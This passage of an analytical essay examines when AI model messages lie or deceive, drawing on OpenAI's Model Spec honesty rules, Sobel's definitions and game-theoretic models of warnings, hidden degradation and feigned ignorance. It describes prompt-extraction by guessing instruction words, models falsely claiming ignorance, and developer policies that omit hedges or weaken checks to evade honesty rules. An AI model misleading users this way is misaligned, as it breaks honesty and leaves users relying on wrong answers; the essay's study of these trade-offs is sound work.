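Published rules don't fully solve this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need "a clear public framework" for how AI models should behave. The Model Spec is OpenAI's version of such a framework, but it describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it, as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

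Even accurate figures can mislead if they are averages. Suppose a model attaches "75% likely to be right" to equal numbers of mathematical and medical answers, and 95% of the mathematical answers and 55% of the medical ones are right. The label is perfectly calibrated overall. But with the running example's payoffs, a user who trusts the label loses an average of 0.8 per answer if they ask only medical questions, and gains 0.8 if they ask only mathematical ones. The medical user would need the figures for each topic to see that they should ignore the label.

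### Developers' published rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which it lists in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue.

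An earlier version from October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sets out detailed honesty rules, though OpenAI may have changed some of them since. By default, a model shouldn't lie "by commission", which means making statements it knows are untrue. Nor should it lie "by omission", which means deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

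1. a good answer
2. a refusal
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission
5. revealing confidential information

A model should refuse to answer rather than mislead anyone, unless misleading someone is the only way to avoid revealing a protected secret. Protected secrets are hazardous information and instructions that someone has explicitly marked as confidential.

OpenAI makes the exception because a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose a model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The model can safely refuse, because it would also refuse if they didn't. But if the user quotes the opening words of the instructions and asks whether the model recognises them, a refusal confirms the guess, since the model would have answered normally if the guess had been wrong. An attacker could reconstruct the text this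 way, one word at a time. The 2025 rules therefore tell the model to answer as if it didn't know.

Ordinary refusals should be more open. If a business that builds on the model allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it misleading to give kilometres without comment. If a user asks why the model won't write explicit material, the rules require it to explain that OpenAI's policies prohibit this instead of repeating "I can't help with that".

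However, the business can override the honesty default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells its chatbot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves a reply in which the chatbot says it isn't sure. OpenAI warns that using its models to mislead people may violate its usage policies, but the model is still supposed to follow the company's instruction.

The 2025 rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The developer's best policy in the running example breaks this rule, because its whole advantage comes from omitting hedges that would have stopped the user from relying on wrong answers. The 2025 rules also forbid a model from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, which would rule out the clarifying questions in Bimaj's chatbot.

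When Anthropic made the Fable 5 safeguard visible, it stated a principle to users: "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). By adding "and why," Anthropic promised an explanation as well as a notice that the model has changed.

### Which messages lie or deceive

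The table applies Sobel's definitions and OpenAI's 2025 rules to the messages from earlier sections. OpenAI wrote the rules for what a model says and does, so they apply only by analogy to warnings and model switches that other software controls.

| Message | Is it a lie? | Is it deceptive by Sobel's definition? | OpenAI's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the real reason | No | No | Acceptable when the model can't give a good answer |
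| Refusal without a reason | No | Yes, if the model could have given a reason that the user would believe | Better than any lie, but not enough if the user asks why |
| Refusal with a false reason, such as "I don't know" | Yes | Yes, if the user believes it | A last resort to protect confidential or hazardous information |
| Random warning on a request that nobody will review | "A reviewer is reading this" is a lie, but "a reviewer may read this" need not be | Yes, if the developer already knows that nobody will review it | A false claim would be a lie of commission |
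| Deliberately vague hedge on an answer the model knows is wrong | Not if it describes the label's record | Yes, if a clearer hedge was available | Breaks the rule on expressing uncertainty |
| Visible fallback | No | Not about which model answered | Fits the rules on openness |
| Hidden degradation | Not if every statement in the answer is true | Yes, because a notice would have corrected the user's belief | A lie of omission |

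Sobel's definition treats refusals without a reason as deceptive, though few people would. Mahon's definition, which Pawlick and colleagues quote, is also broad. It includes intentionally preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, so even a polite refusal to share a secret might count.

OpenAI's ranking makes a more useful distinction by placing refusals above lies of omission. Someone who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, which they would have no reason to do if the answer had been secretly weakened. Visible fallback differs from hidden degradation in the same way, even if the user gets an equally weak answer in both cases.

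### Deceiving attackers

Defenders of computer networks routinely deceive attackers. Pawlick and colleagues argue that firewalls, encryption and access controls can't fully stop modern attacks. Attackers can study a network from inside unnoticed, while the defender knows little about them. Deception helps correct this imbalance. Privacy tools also use deception. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends random search queries so that search engines can't build an accurate profile of its user.

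On this view, an attacker has no right to accurate information about the defences he is trying to break. OpenAI similarly compares a model that feigns ignorance to an employee of high integrity who protects confidential information. Each honest refusal would also help the attacker by showing him which wording to change.

The objection is that benign users receive the same messages. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user lists the steps for combining three chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any use for them. The steps would produce a chemical weapon. In the approved reply, the model says that it isn't aware of any such use, but that the steps sound like some kind of industrial synthesis. OpenAI calls this a lie of omission. But if the model recognises the recipe, it has asserted something false, so the reply is a lie by Sobel's definition.

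An attacker who gets this reply learns nothing, but the same reply would falsely reassure a worried employee who had found the steps in a colleague's notebook. A refusal would at least suggest to the employee that something was wrong.

OpenAI says that such prompts are extremely unlikely in normal use, which is a good defence if true. But that defence wouldn't justify sending false replies to everyone a broad filter flags. If one request in a hundred is hostile, about 86% of the requests flagged by the illustrative classifier used earlier are benign, so giving a false reason for every flagged refusal would deceive about six benign users for each attacker.

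Decoys such as honeypots avoid this problem because legitimate users have no reason to access them. A public chat model can't separate attackers from legitimate users as reliably. The case for deceiving attackers is therefore strongest when almost nobody else would send the request, and weakest for questions like the one about cleaning products.

### Honesty as a limit on permitted messages

A developer can build honesty into the design problem by restricting which messages the model may send in each state. A ban on false statements adds one condition to the linear program:

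$$\pi(m\mid\omega)=0\quad\text{whenever }\omega\notin\Theta_m.$$

This condition is linear, so once the developer has decided which action each message should lead to, a standard solver can still find the best policy.

In the running example, the ban doesn't change the developer's payoff if users know the policy. The model can truthfully say "this answer is wrong" about half of the wrong answers and give all other answers without comment. The user understands that an answer without comment is right 75% of the time and relies on those answers, which make up 80% of the total, as before.

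The ban does help users who take words literally. If they read nothing into the lack of a comment, they still think the answer is right with probability 0.6, so they ignore the answer. The cautious user who lost 1.2 by trusting the word "confident" would now lose nothing.

A ban on deception, in Sobel's sense, is stronger. With two states, it allows only policies that reveal everything or nothing. If two messages led to different beliefs, the model would have to send the more favourable one with every right answer and the less favourable one with every wrong answer, which would reveal whether the answer was right. A third possible rule would require the model to always tell the whole truth.

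The table shows the best result a developer or defender can achieve under each rule, assuming that everyone knows the policy.

| Example | No honesty rule | No false statements | No deception | Whole truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance when 60% of answers are right | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Reliance when 90% of answers are right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Developer's payoff in the vague-hedge example, with 20% adversarial users | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
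| Defender's payoff in the air-marshal example | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −1.10 |

In the first row, the two stricter rules raise the user's expected gain from 0 to 0.6. In the second row, the ban on deception doesn't help the user, because the developer can have the model reveal nothing. In the third row, strict honesty cuts the developer's payoff by at least half.

In the air marshal example, the captain can obey the ban on false statements by announcing that a marshal "may be on board". Under a ban on deception, the captain can do no better than stay silent on every flight. If the captain must tell the whole truth, the attacker strikes every flight without a marshal.

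An honesty rule can also help a developer that can't commit to a policy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models, which Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, where senders can withhold information but not lie. A sender without commitment then ends up revealing everything. If an authority could enforce a ban on lying in the running example, reliance would rise from zero to 60%, and the user's gain from zero to 0.6. Sobel similarly concludes that the ability to lie hurts both sides on average in standard cheap-talk games.

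### Deciding later and knowing less

The defender in the marshals example must choose between honesty and deterrence because the captain already knows whether a marshal is on board. A developer that reviews requests afterwards doesn't have to make this choice. Suppose it shows a warning on 90% of requests, chosen at random, and later reviews half of the requests that got a warning and none of the others. It still reviews 45% of all requests, and an attacker who sees the warning still faces a 50% chance of review. With the payoffs from the marshals example, the developer would get −0.2, the same as when the captain bluffs.

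When the warning appears, nobody yet knows whether a reviewer will read the request, so the notice can state "we review half of the requests that get this warning" without withholding anything. The hospital also decides which accesses to audit after showing its warnings. In both cases the notice is honest only if the defender intends to carry out the promised reviews.

A developer could use the same idea to get around an honesty rule about answers by replacing the model's accurate check with a cruder one that passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The model would accurately report whether each answer passed, which is all the information it would have, but users would again rely on 80% of answers and gain nothing.

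Sobel observes that a law against lying might need to judge statements by an objective standard instead of by the speaker's beliefs. Even that standard would allow this policy, because the answer did pass the check. To prevent it, an honesty rule would also have to cover what a developer allows its model to find out.
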